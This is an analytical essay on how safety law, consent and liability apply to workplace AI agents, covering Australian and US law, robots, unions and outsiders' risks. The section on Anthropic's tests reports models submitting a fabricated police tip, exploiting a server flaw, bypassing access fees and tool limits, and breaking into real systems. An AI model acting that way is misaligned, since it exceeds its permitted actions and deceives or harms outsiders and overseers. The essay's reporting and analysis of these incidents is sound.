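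Most of the Act is not yet in force. Only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines on union inspections began in February, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW. The regulator must consult the public on these guidelines and publish them. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says the rest of the Act can start no sooner than a month after publication. The law firm Holding Redlich thinks the new duties could begin without waiting for the guidelines, but the government has to proclaim a date either way. The opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election, due in March 2027.

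The new duties protect only workers. If an agent sends a repair crew on so many jobs that the driver falls asleep at the wheel and hits a family's car, the duties cover the driver but not the family. The family would have to rely on the older duty to "other persons", which the Act leaves in place. The union's power to enter doesn't help them either, because the suspected breach must relate to or affect a worker.

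The fourth listed risk may be an exception. The other three refer to workers, but this one refers to discrimination "in the conduct of the business". Suppose an agent that allocates jobs to home-care nurses learns to avoid a district where most patients belong to one ethnic group. On a literal reading, the business would have to consider that risk even though the victims are patients. But a court might well decide that, in a safety statute about workers, the phrase means discrimination between workers. Even on the literal reading, the business would only have to consider the risk, so it might not change anything.

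### A right to be asked, and a right to stop

Safety law often gives workers a say that they would not otherwise have. In Britain, regulations require employers to consult union safety representatives in good time about the health and safety consequences of introducing new technology, and a 1989 European directive has a similar rule. In New South Wales, employers must consult workers whenever proposing a change that may affect the workers' health or safety.

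A duty to consult workers can help with agents that change after deployment. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, published guidance in July 2026 warning that changing an existing AI system, like introducing a new one, may change the risks, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. If a supplier replaces the model inside an agent that directs forklifts, the employer may therefore have to consult workers again. The same replacement would probably not reopen a contract under Canada's rules on technological change, though.

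However, many employers seem to consult workers little. Sugue (2026) reported in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* that Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), told a parliamentary inquiry that workers had little meaningful consultation on AI. In October, a national review of the model safety laws had recommended stronger consultation rights and a national strategy on AI, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). If the model laws come to cover the same matters as the New South Wales Act, the state must review its Act.

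Workers have more power when the danger is immediate. In New South Wales, an elected and trained safety representative can tell colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and imminent risk. American employers have no general duty to consult on safety, but in *Whirlpool* (1980) the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects employees who refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, if there is no time to call an inspector. Two men had refused to walk on a wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Workers can therefore refuse a serious danger, but accepting one does not release the employer from its duty.

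### Which dangers of AI agents the law covers

Safety law fits an agent best when the agent moves something heavy. It fits less well when the agent only makes decisions.

| What the agent does | US general duty clause | New South Wales safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a robot that could strike a worker | Covered | Covered |
| Sets a pace that strains backs and wrists | Covered if the employer or its industry recognises the hazard | Covered |
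| Monitors staff so closely that they become ill with anxiety | Probably not, because the harm must be physical | Covered, because health includes mental health |
| Causes an injury to a customer or passer-by | Not covered | Covered by the duty to other persons |
| Takes over a worker's job | Not covered | Not covered, though the stress of a badly managed change may be |
| Refuses a customer a loan | Not covered | Not covered |

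An American employer might defend a punishing quota by calling it a policy, as American Cyanamid did with its sterilisation rule. The court accepted that defence because the rule did not affect employees while they were working. It should fail for a quota, which mainly affects employees while they work. OSHA has already used the general duty clause to cite employers for the strain of warehouse work, and in December 2024 Amazon settled a group of these citations for $145,000.

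It is harder for OSHA to prove that a hazard is recognised. The government relied largely on SeaWorld's own incident reports to prove that the company knew of the danger. A new AI agent has no such history, and a careful employer that logs every near miss creates evidence against itself. OSHA can also show that the industry as a whole recognises a hazard, which helps once several firms have had similar accidents. The New South Wales test covers what the business ought reasonably to know as well as what it does know, so ignorance is a weaker excuse there.

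Under the New South Wales statute, more than one business can have the same duty, and none can transfer its own to another. If a contract limits a business's control over a hazard, the business must still do what it could have done without that contract. For example, if a warehouse rented an agent on terms that stopped the warehouse from changing the pace settings, it would have to meet its duty as if it could change them. Holding Redlich also advises that a business remains responsible for safety risks even if someone else's algorithm allocates the work.

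Several of the risks that workers and outsiders worry about most, such as redundancy or an unfair refusal of credit, are not health and safety risks. The leak of a customer's file, which an agent acting outside the firm could cause in seconds, is not one either.

### What robots have done to injury rates

Robots have a much longer safety record than AI agents. Larry Layne, of the US government's occupational safety research institute, counted 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. That is few compared with the thousands of Americans who die at work each year, and robots have probably prevented many injuries by taking over dangerous tasks.

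In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Rania Gihleb, Osea Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared American areas whose industries had adopted many robots with areas whose industries had adopted few. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, roughly the gap between an average area and one with clearly more robots than most, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. But the more exposed areas also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. In Germany, the researchers found less disability and no clear effect on mental health, possibly because workers there were more likely to keep their jobs when robots arrived. An employer's injury records would show the fall in accidents but not what happened to people who no longer worked there.

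Results at Amazon's warehouses are more mixed. The robots there bring shelves to pickers, who no longer walk miles a day. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal analysed the company's internal records for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots. It reported that pickers who used to handle about 100 items an hour had to handle up to 400. Amazon disputed the conclusion and said it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other firms.

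In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran later studied the injury figures Amazon's warehouses report to the government. They found that warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. The two studies' findings on severe injuries differ, perhaps because they cover different years and compare different warehouses. Both studies are consistent with robots removing some heavy work and leaving people to repeat the remaining movements much faster.

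These results matter for consent because employers decide on robots and quotas separately. A picker might agree to a robot that saves her walking and learn only later that the employer has raised her quota. The harm to her wrists comes mostly from the quota, so she would need to know about it before agreeing. A safety inspector can also order the employer to change it.

### Driverless tractors in California

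Since the 1970s, California has required self-propelled farm machines to have an operator at the controls while they are moving, with narrow exceptions. Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of self-driving electric tractors, asked the state to change the rule. The decision belonged to California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. The governor appoints its seven members to represent employers, labour, safety and health specialists and the general public.

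Monarch argued that drivers are safest off the tractor. Tractors roll over and crush people, and drivers breathe in pesticide and dust. Worker representatives were more concerned about people on foot. A farm worker bending over a row of vines has to trust that the machine behind her will detect her, and evidence from a few trial sites could not show how reliably it would do so on thousands of farms. The board rejected the petition in June 2022.

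The two sides were talking about different workers. The driver would probably be safer, if he kept his job, but the pickers would face a new risk for little benefit. A vote of all the farm's staff could approve the tractor over the objections of either the drivers or the pickers. Many Californian farm workers are seasonal migrants who work for labour contractors, so they may have moved on before anyone asks for their consent. A public rule protects them whether or not anyone asks.

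The rule also protects drivers' jobs, which gives unions a reason to defend it whatever the evidence on safety. Monarch had an equally strong interest in opposing it. A board deciding on safety grounds can discount both interests, but it must be ready to change its mind as the data improve. A rule written for the tractors of the 1970s could keep exposing people to a danger that machines could now remove.

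### Is it paternalism?

The strongest objection to safety rules is that they can give workers protection they value less than the money they could have had instead. In the earlier example of dangerous machinery, the firm paid each worker an extra $480 a year because a guard would have cost $900. The New South Wales test would probably require the guard, because cost counts against a safety measure mainly when it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and $900 is less than twice the $480 the workers would accept. Yet if the firm had left the guard off and paid an extra $600, it would have saved $300 compared with fitting the guard, and each worker would have had $120 more than she wanted for taking the risk.

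One reason to doubt that workers can consent to unsafe work is that many do not know the risk or cannot easily find another job. But this could justify better information and stronger unions as easily as compulsory safety guards on machines, and it does not apply to a whale trainer who understands the animals better than any inspector.

One worker's acceptance of danger can put pressure on others to accept it too. Suppose an AI agent ranks 100 warehouse pickers by speed, and the manager dismisses the slowest ten each year. At 300 items an hour, nobody gets hurt. One picker speeds up to 330 to avoid dismissal, and the others follow. Soon everyone works at 330 and has sore wrists, and the manager still dismisses ten. Each picker chose her own speed, but all of them would have been better off with a limit of 300. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem among ice hockey players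 in 1973. They went without helmets to gain a small advantage, though many would have voted for a rule making everyone wear one.

This argument answers Kavanaugh's question without assuming that officials know workers' interests better than workers do. The pickers want the limit but cannot get it by acting alone. The argument also explains why the SeaWorld trainers' individual acceptance of the risk was weak evidence of what they wanted as a group, since a trainer who refused to get close to a whale might have lost her place in the show.

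The pickers could instead vote for the limit through their union, which would respect their choices more than a statute does. But a rival warehouse without a union could still run at 330 and take their employer's customers. The pressure argument also does not cover every danger. For example, a lone test pilot who accepts a risk for a large fee may put no pressure on anybody, and in that case paternalism is a serious objection.

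Safety law still leaves many decisions about risk to workers. Employers must do only what is feasible or reasonably practicable, and some danger remains in roofing, nursing and mining even then. Workers accept that danger when they take the job, and *Johnson Controls* stops employers from making the choice for women by barring them from the work. A union can also bargain for more protection than the law requires. For example, an agreement that an AI agent may direct forklifts only in aisles without people is valid if it adds to the employer's safety measures, but it cannot replace a fence that the law requires.

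## Who outside the workplace bears the risk of an AI agent?

An agreement that keeps forklifts away from people protects everyone in the warehouse, but an AI agent with a web browser can affect people outside the building. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision. A workplace agent can create externalities by acting on other people's computer systems, handling customers' data, making decisions about applicants or patients, moving machines in public places, or failing at many firms at once because they all rent the same model.

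### Anthropic's tests on real websites

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It filled in a form on the police website and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The website had given no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

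Anthropic ran an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Nobody had told the model to mislead the police. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

The tip went to spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Poor monitoring explains the 72 days but not the next nine, which Anthropic may have spent checking what else its models had done.

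Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes this case and others. The company's models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. They also bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

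According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Employers usually like persistence in their staff and will want it in agents too, so developers may find it hard to train away without making agents less useful.

The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains its models. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic conceded its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, is not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and using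 a computer, both of which most office agents need.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than some earlier ones. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Fortune (2026). A fourth break-in happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

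Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

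The cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so they probably overstate how often an office agent would break into a stranger's server. The Philadelphia test was closer to office work. The model had a browser, a vague task and an incomplete list of forbidden actions, and many employers will set up their agents in much the same way.

No one outside Anthropic had agreed to the tests. Even if its staff had approved them unanimously, the Philadelphia police would still have received the tip. In the AI industry, "internal deployment" means that an organisation uses a system only for its own purposes, but such a system can still affect people outside the organisation.

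### Customers, applicants and road users

Drift is an AI chat agent that firms put on their websites to answer visitors' questions. It can add what it learns to a firm's sales records, so it holds digital keys to them. In August 2025 thieves stole these keys from Drift's owner, Salesloft, and used them to copy customer records. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

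Cloudflare, an internet company that used Salesloft's Drift agent, told its customers to treat any password they had put in a support request as stolen. The agent had not misbehaved, but each firm that gave it access had put its own customers at risk. Cloudflare's customers had no contract with Salesloft and may never have heard of Drift.

Job applicants can be unaware of the software that assesses them. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and that they all rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the ruling did not decide whether it does.

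Applicants would be in the same position if an AI agent did the screening. The employer's staff may not notice a problem with the agent, because they never work with the people it rejects.

Machines in public places can endanger people who have no dealings with the firm. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. No child was hurt, and Waymo issued a recall in December.

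Outsiders can also gain from such machines. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving and found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but unlike them, all the cars in a fleet are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

### One model in many firms

Firms that rent the same model could also share its mistakes. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse a particular good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is one in ten.

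Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so its managers and staff wouldn't notice a difference. They might all have agreed to use the software because they had good evidence that it was right nine times out of ten.

Using different suppliers would only partly reduce the risk of AI agents making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

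Documented cases of one model making the same mistake at many firms are hard to find. The Drift theft spread through a shared supplier, but stolen keys caused it. Firms seldom disclose which model made a bad decision, so such a failure could look like several unrelated ones.

### A deal that leaves everyone together worse off

In the earlier bargaining example, an agent saved a firm $100,000 and cost its workers $60,000. The two sides together were $40,000 better off, and workers who could block the agent received $80,000 for accepting it. If the agent also costs outsiders $50,000, the result is different:

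| In thousands of dollars | Before any payment | After the firm pays the workers 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 100 | 20 |
| Workers | −60 | 20 |
| Firm and workers together | 40 | 40 |
| Outsiders | −50 | −50 |
| Everyone | −10 | −10 |

Suppose a firm and its workers each gain $20,000 from deploying an AI agent, while people outside the workplace lose $50,000. The firm and its workers will sign, even though everyone together is $10,000 worse off. Stronger unions would not change this, because bargaining power decides only how the two sides divide their $40,000, and the outsiders lose $50,000 under any split.

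Coase's reasoning suggests the outsiders could pay to stop the agent. They would pay up to $50,000, and the firm and its workers would accept anything above $40,000, so a payment of $45,000 would suit both sides. But if the loss falls on 50,000 people at $1 each, none has much reason to find the others and negotiate, and most would not know the agent existed.

A net gain would not settle whether the deployment was fair. If the people who agreed to it gained $40,000 and outsiders lost $30,000, everyone together would be $10,000 better off, and an economist could call the agent efficient. But the outsiders would have lost money under an agreement they had no part in.

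### Should everyone affected have a say?

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This all-affected principle, unlike the all-subjected principle, would give loan applicants a claim to be heard about a bank's software.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, the vote must extend to everyone whom any possible decision might affect. His reason was that nobody knows who will actually be affected until the decision has been made. He accepted that almost everyone in the world should therefore have a vote on almost everything. Since that is impractical, he also considered second-best arrangements, such as limiting a group's power to harm outsiders or making it compensate them.

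Critics see this as a reason to reject the principle. Nearly every act affects someone, and we don't think everyone affected should have a say. Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice greatly affects the three she turns down, but nobody thinks the four men should vote on whom she marries.

This objection shows that being affected by a decision does not by itself give someone a say in it, but it leaves room for a narrower principle based on what people have a claim to. The rejected suitors had no claim to what they lost, and neither does a shop that loses customers because its rival's agent answers questions faster. A person does have a claim to what she loses when a thief copies her passwords or a car nearly hits her.

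Loan applicants have no right to a loan, but they do have a right to a decision free from unlawful discrimination. A narrower principle would therefore give them a say over how the software is tested for bias, but perhaps not over the interest rate.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed another limit in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. The residents beside the chemical plant would then have much more say than someone who once received a badly written email from an agent. This rule makes the principle more plausible, but somebody still has to measure the stakes, and the firm is usually the first to know what its agent can do.

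### When is it fair to put others at risk?

Most people whom an agent puts at risk will never be harmed, so it is not obvious what they can complain about. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson started from the idea that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asked what could override that right.

Adding up gains and losses would not settle whether a risk to outsiders is acceptable, because a large benefit to some people could outweigh danger to others who get nothing from it. Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because each person could then veto almost anything others wanted to do, including driving to work.

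Hansson based his answer on the exchange of risks. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive, so the arrangement can be fair to all. People can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. He concluded that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage.

Hansson's rule deals better than Goodin's with the objection that almost every act affects someone, because it allows people to impose ordinary risks without asking everyone first. If most firms let agents email strangers, and most people get quicker answers as a result, it may be fair that some people occasionally receive a confused message.

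The Philadelphia tip is harder to judge. The police ran no agents that imposed similar risks on Anthropic. The company could reply that everyone benefits when developers find out what their models do, and that without such tests the police might receive many more false tips. This is a serious argument for testing, but a weaker one for testing on live websites. Anthropic could probably have learned much of the same from copies of web pages, at less risk to others, and it has since decided that its internal evaluations can continue without live access, at least for now.

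Equity would also require that outsiders learn quickly when something goes wrong. Until the police knew about the tip, they could not have corrected their records or complained. A risk that might be acceptable with prompt notice is harder to defend when the people exposed to it find out 81 days later.

Hansson's rule does not specify who decides whether the whole system is fair. The firm imposing the risk is badly placed to judge, and so are its workers if they are paid to accept the agent.

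### The case for relying on liability

Many economists and lawyers would say that firms don't need to ask outsiders in advance, because firms must already pay for the harm they do. The bargaining example shows how this could work. If the firm had to compensate the outsiders for their $50,000 loss, the agent would be worth only $50,000 to it. The workers want at least $60,000, so there would be no deal, and the firm would not deploy the harmful agent even if no official inspected it.

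This has advantages. A firm usually knows more than a regulator about its own agent and can choose the cheapest precaution, and harmless agents face no delay. Courts have also been skeptical of attempts to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

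Insurers add to the pressure when they charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them, and reputation matters too. Anthropic published its October report as part of an effort to be open about what its models do, though most of the incidents in it had done little damage. Where an agent could injure somebody, British and New South Wales safety law already requires firms to protect people they do not employ.

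For most office agents this is probably enough. If an agent sends a customer the wrong invoice, she complains and the firm corrects it. She can see the harm, she knows who caused it, and the firm can afford to put it right.

### Harm that nobody can trace

Liability works only if the victim knows that something happened and can find out who did it. The Philadelphia police found the false tip only after Anthropic told them where to look. Applicants whom an agent refuses have even less evidence, because a wrongful refusal looks the same as a fair one.

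Some agents now act through people they hire, which makes it harder to trace who is responsible. *The Shadow Boss* (Lee, 2026) discusses Rentahuman.ai, a platform launched in February 2026 where AI agents can book people for physical tasks. Lee found that it did not check users' identities, offered no insurance and had no clear rules on liability. If an agent paid someone to "inspect" a building and the owner objected, the police would find the visitor on the premises but might never find whoever had set up the agent. Lee's scenarios are deliberately speculative, but the platform is real and attracted tens of thousands of sign-ups within two days.

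Reputation has a similar weakness. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, found embarrassing incidents and published them. A company that never searched would have had nothing to publish and would have looked safer. In September 2026, according to ABC News, the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement to police themselves, which Donald Trump called "morally binding". Breaking it may damage a company's reputation only if somebody finds out.

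### Small losses and large ones

A person who loses $1 will not hire a lawyer. Class actions, in which many people sue together, are meant to solve this, but American courts have narrowed them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court, because a risk that never led to harm was not enough.

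Liability may not protect people from risks that never lead to harm. For example, an AI agent might leave a million customers' files exposed to theft for a year. If no one stole the files, the customers would probably have no claim for damages in federal court, and the firm would have saved the cost of securing them.

Even a successful claim may bring little compensation. The genetic-testing company 23andMe agreed in 2024 to pay $30 million over a breach that exposed the data of about 6.4 million American customers, or less than $5 each. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, so its customers had to compete with its other creditors.

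A firm that can go bankrupt has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster. Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm worth $10 million deploys an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $200,000 a year would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but a firm that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

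The workers would not necessarily correct this. They could lose their jobs if the firm collapsed, but they would not owe the victims anything, and the safeguard might be paid for with money that could have gone to wages.

Insurance could make up part of the difference, since an insurer that might have to pay far more than $10 million would charge for the danger or insist on the safeguard. However, a firm with little to lose has little reason to buy that much cover. Insurers are also unsure how to price the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but a firm has to choose to buy one.

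## Can a union or a company's staff speak for the public?

People outside a firm who cannot rely on compensation if its AI agent harms them may still have allies inside it. A nurse can object to software that endangers her patients, and an engineer may notice a fault in a model long before the public hears of it. Two legal scholars go much further, arguing that a union bargaining over AI acts for the public and that government agencies should not override its agreements.

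Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, build on early modern Protestant writers who thought that rulers hold power only by agreement with the people they rule. Their reasoning about unions has five steps:

1. AI systems that control access to benefits, jobs or housing exercise a form of public power.
2. Public power comes from the people, so the people must govern these systems.
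3. The people act through bodies that represent them, and at work that body is the union.
4. AI now assigns shifts and tracks productivity, so its use is a term of employment that a union can bargain over.
5. Agencies should therefore respect the terms that unions win and not replace them with guidelines of their own.

### The workers and the people

Welfare offices and immigration agencies exercise public power when they use AI, and Mei and Broyde mostly have such cases in mind. An insurer's AI claims agent is different, because nobody delegated public power to the insurer. Even if using the agent did count as exercising public power, the insurer's claims handlers would be the wrong people to control it. The police exercise public power too, and few people think a police union alone should decide whether officers use facial recognition.

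Mei and Broyde also use "the people" to mean both the American people as a whole, who authorise the government, and the workers a union represents, who authorise the union. An insurer's 200,000 policyholders have no vote in its claims handlers' union, so the union has no authority from them.

The cited labour cases do not fill this gap. In *Fibreboard* the Supreme Court upheld an order by the National Labor Relations Board, so an agency was enforcing the duty to bargain. In *Colgate-Palmolive-Peet* (1949) the Court stopped the Board from setting aside a union contract. But the employer had used that contract to dismiss 37 workers whom the union had expelled for supporting a rival union, so the case is a poor example of people governing themselves. Congress had banned new contracts of that kind two years before the ruling, which shows that elected politicians can also restrict bargained terms.

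A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Mei and Broyde also want tenant unions, city councils and tribal governments to decide about AI within their own domains, so perhaps each group should govern only the AI that makes decisions about its members. A nurses' union would have a strong claim over software that sets nurses' shifts, and an official would need a good reason to override the union's contract. The union would have no such claim over software that decides when patients go home.

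### Kaiser Permanente's agreement

Unions can still protect outsiders without authority from them if both want the same thing, and hospitals are a good place to look for examples. In August 2025 Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit that insures and treats 12.9 million Americans, agreed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the talks, describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* and call the result a landmark.

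After more than 150 hours of work, 17 union representatives and 17 managers agreed to set up a task force with five members from each side. The task force will hear about AI projects affecting two or more of Kaiser's regions and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will also suggest problems that AI might solve.

Patients came up often in the talks. Participants said that some patients, especially in Black communities, feared misuse of their data, and both sides wanted to preserve human contact. None of the 34 negotiators represented patients, however. Kaiser's AI principles call for patients' awareness and consent "whenever possible", but its agreement with the unions does not mention patients' consent.

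Even the workers have only weak remedies. Under *AI and Technology* (2025), an agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, the task force cannot stop a deployment. Kaiser must tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but workers can pursue a dispute about this only under their local contracts. Kochan and colleagues found that the agreement's statement of shared values sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Staff have separate protection against lay-offs, dating from the early years of Kaiser's partnership with its unions.

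The unions wanted a say from the moment someone defined the problem AI was meant to solve. Managers doubted this was workable, and one warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to grievances. The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Without that list, the unions can hardly check the tools on patients' behalf.

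Kochan had presented his ideas on worker involvement to both sides before the talks, and both had the right to comment on a draft of the report. The report anticipates benefits for patients, but it was written before there were any results to measure. The wider relationship has also deteriorated. After two strikes and the end of national bargaining in February 2026, the AI terms survived as an addendum to each local contract.

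Kaiser's workers also gain when Kaiser saves money, because they earn bonuses for meeting some cost targets. In a flier, UFCW Local 324 (2025), one of the unions in the Alliance, credited members with $230 million in recurring savings in 2023 and 2024 and said joint marketing brought in about $100 million a year. Patients also want affordable care, but a worker whose bonus depends on lower costs is not a neutral judge of software that saves money by cutting nurses' time with patients.

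Other Kaiser unions have been more confrontational. In March 2026 about 2,400 mental health workers in Northern California struck for a day, partly because they feared that Kaiser would replace therapists with AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Kaiser called this false and does not currently use AI for therapy. The therapists also objected to losing time for patients' notes and messages. Patients would probably miss that time too.

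### Nurses and their patients

A nurse with too many patients is overworked, and her patients are less safe. Michael Ash and Jean Ann Seago (2004) found that Californian hospitals with unionised nurses had about 5.5% fewer deaths from heart attacks than similar hospitals without them. To win better staffing, however, nurses may have to strike, which can harm patients. Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner (2012) studied two decades of nurses' strikes in New York State and estimated that patients admitted during a strike were about 18% more likely to die in hospital.

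About 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike in January 2026. The New York State Nurses Association lists safer staffing, protection for immigrant patients and the first safeguards on AI among the gains, along with pay rises of more than 12% over three years. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders, reported that the agreement let nurses follow their own clinical judgement when they disagreed with an AI system but did not stop AI from eliminating their jobs. Patients might care more about nurses' freedom to use their judgement than about their job security.

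The nurses' new contract at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, requires management to meet the union and try to avoid the effects if AI reduces staffing or interferes with patient care. In July, 12 nurses who coordinated care for patients leaving hospital learned that a contractor, Datavant, would take over their work. Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, reports that the nurses have filed a grievance, saying management never met them about the change. Hospital executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply.

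This is a poor answer for patients, who have reason to worry if a hospital does not know how its contractor will look after them. The nurses' grievance may depend on whether Datavant uses AI, but a patient sent home without proper follow-up is equally badly off whether software or an overworked clerk caused it.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a composite scene, drawn from nurses' experiences, in which an older man throws a shoe at a screen because the AI nurse discharging him cannot understand his accent. The human nurse has to sort out the problem, so she too has good reason to want a better system.

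### Bargaining for the common good

Some unions ask outsiders what they want before bargaining begins. Organisers call this bargaining for the common good, a name that spread after a conference at Georgetown University in 2014. Teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, had already worked with parents on their demands. In 2019 teachers in Los Angeles struck for six days and won smaller classes, a full-time nurse in every school, and a hotline and a lawyer for immigrant families.

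A hospital union could do the same with AI. Patients' groups might help it write a clause guaranteeing that every patient can talk to a human before going home, or requiring the hospital to publish its software's error rates. In the private sector, the employer could refuse to discuss some of these terms, since unions may not strike over permissive subjects.

Community groups can help write a union's demands, but only the union's members vote on the settlement. If a clause for patients is the only thing delaying the nurses' pay rise, the patients cannot keep the strike going. According to HealthLeaders' *NYC nurses strike sees wins, but some nurses say contracts fall short* (2026), some New York nurses wanted the Mount Sinai hospitals to resume gender-affirming care for patients under 19, but did not secure it. Many members of the public would have opposed that demand, so a union that speaks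 for people outside it also chooses whose views to represent.

### When workers and outsiders want different things

Protecting jobs can raise prices. In the earlier example, an AI agent would save an insurer $700,000 a year by replacing 20 claims handlers. If the union kept the agent out and the insurer passed on the cost, each of its 200,000 policyholders would pay $3.50 more a year. They might think that worth paying if the agent wrongly refused claims, but if it worked as well as the handlers, they would be paying only to preserve jobs.

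Unions can also favour their present members over future ones, as West Coast dockworkers did in 1960 at the expense of second-tier workers. In 2007 the United Auto Workers let the three big Detroit carmakers pay many new recruits about half the existing hourly rate. The union was trying to save its members' jobs at companies close to bankruptcy, but those recruits had no vote on the deal. The union ended the lower tier in 2023.

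A union may even trade outsiders' safety for pay. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to watch patients' heart monitors at night, and a human check on its alarms would cost $600,000 a year. The hospital offers its 400 nurses either the check or a rise of $1,500 each, which costs the same. If 30,000 patients a year would each pay $30 for the check, it is worth $900,000 to them. The nurses might still vote for the rise, and nobody in the negotiations would have to represent the patients.

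A hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is replacing dozens of technicians who watch heart monitors with AI. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a local resident who feared extra work for the nurses treating her mother. The technicians' union said it was meeting managers to "determine next steps" for the workers affected. Its job is to represent those workers, and American law may give it no right to bargain over anything beyond the effects on its members.

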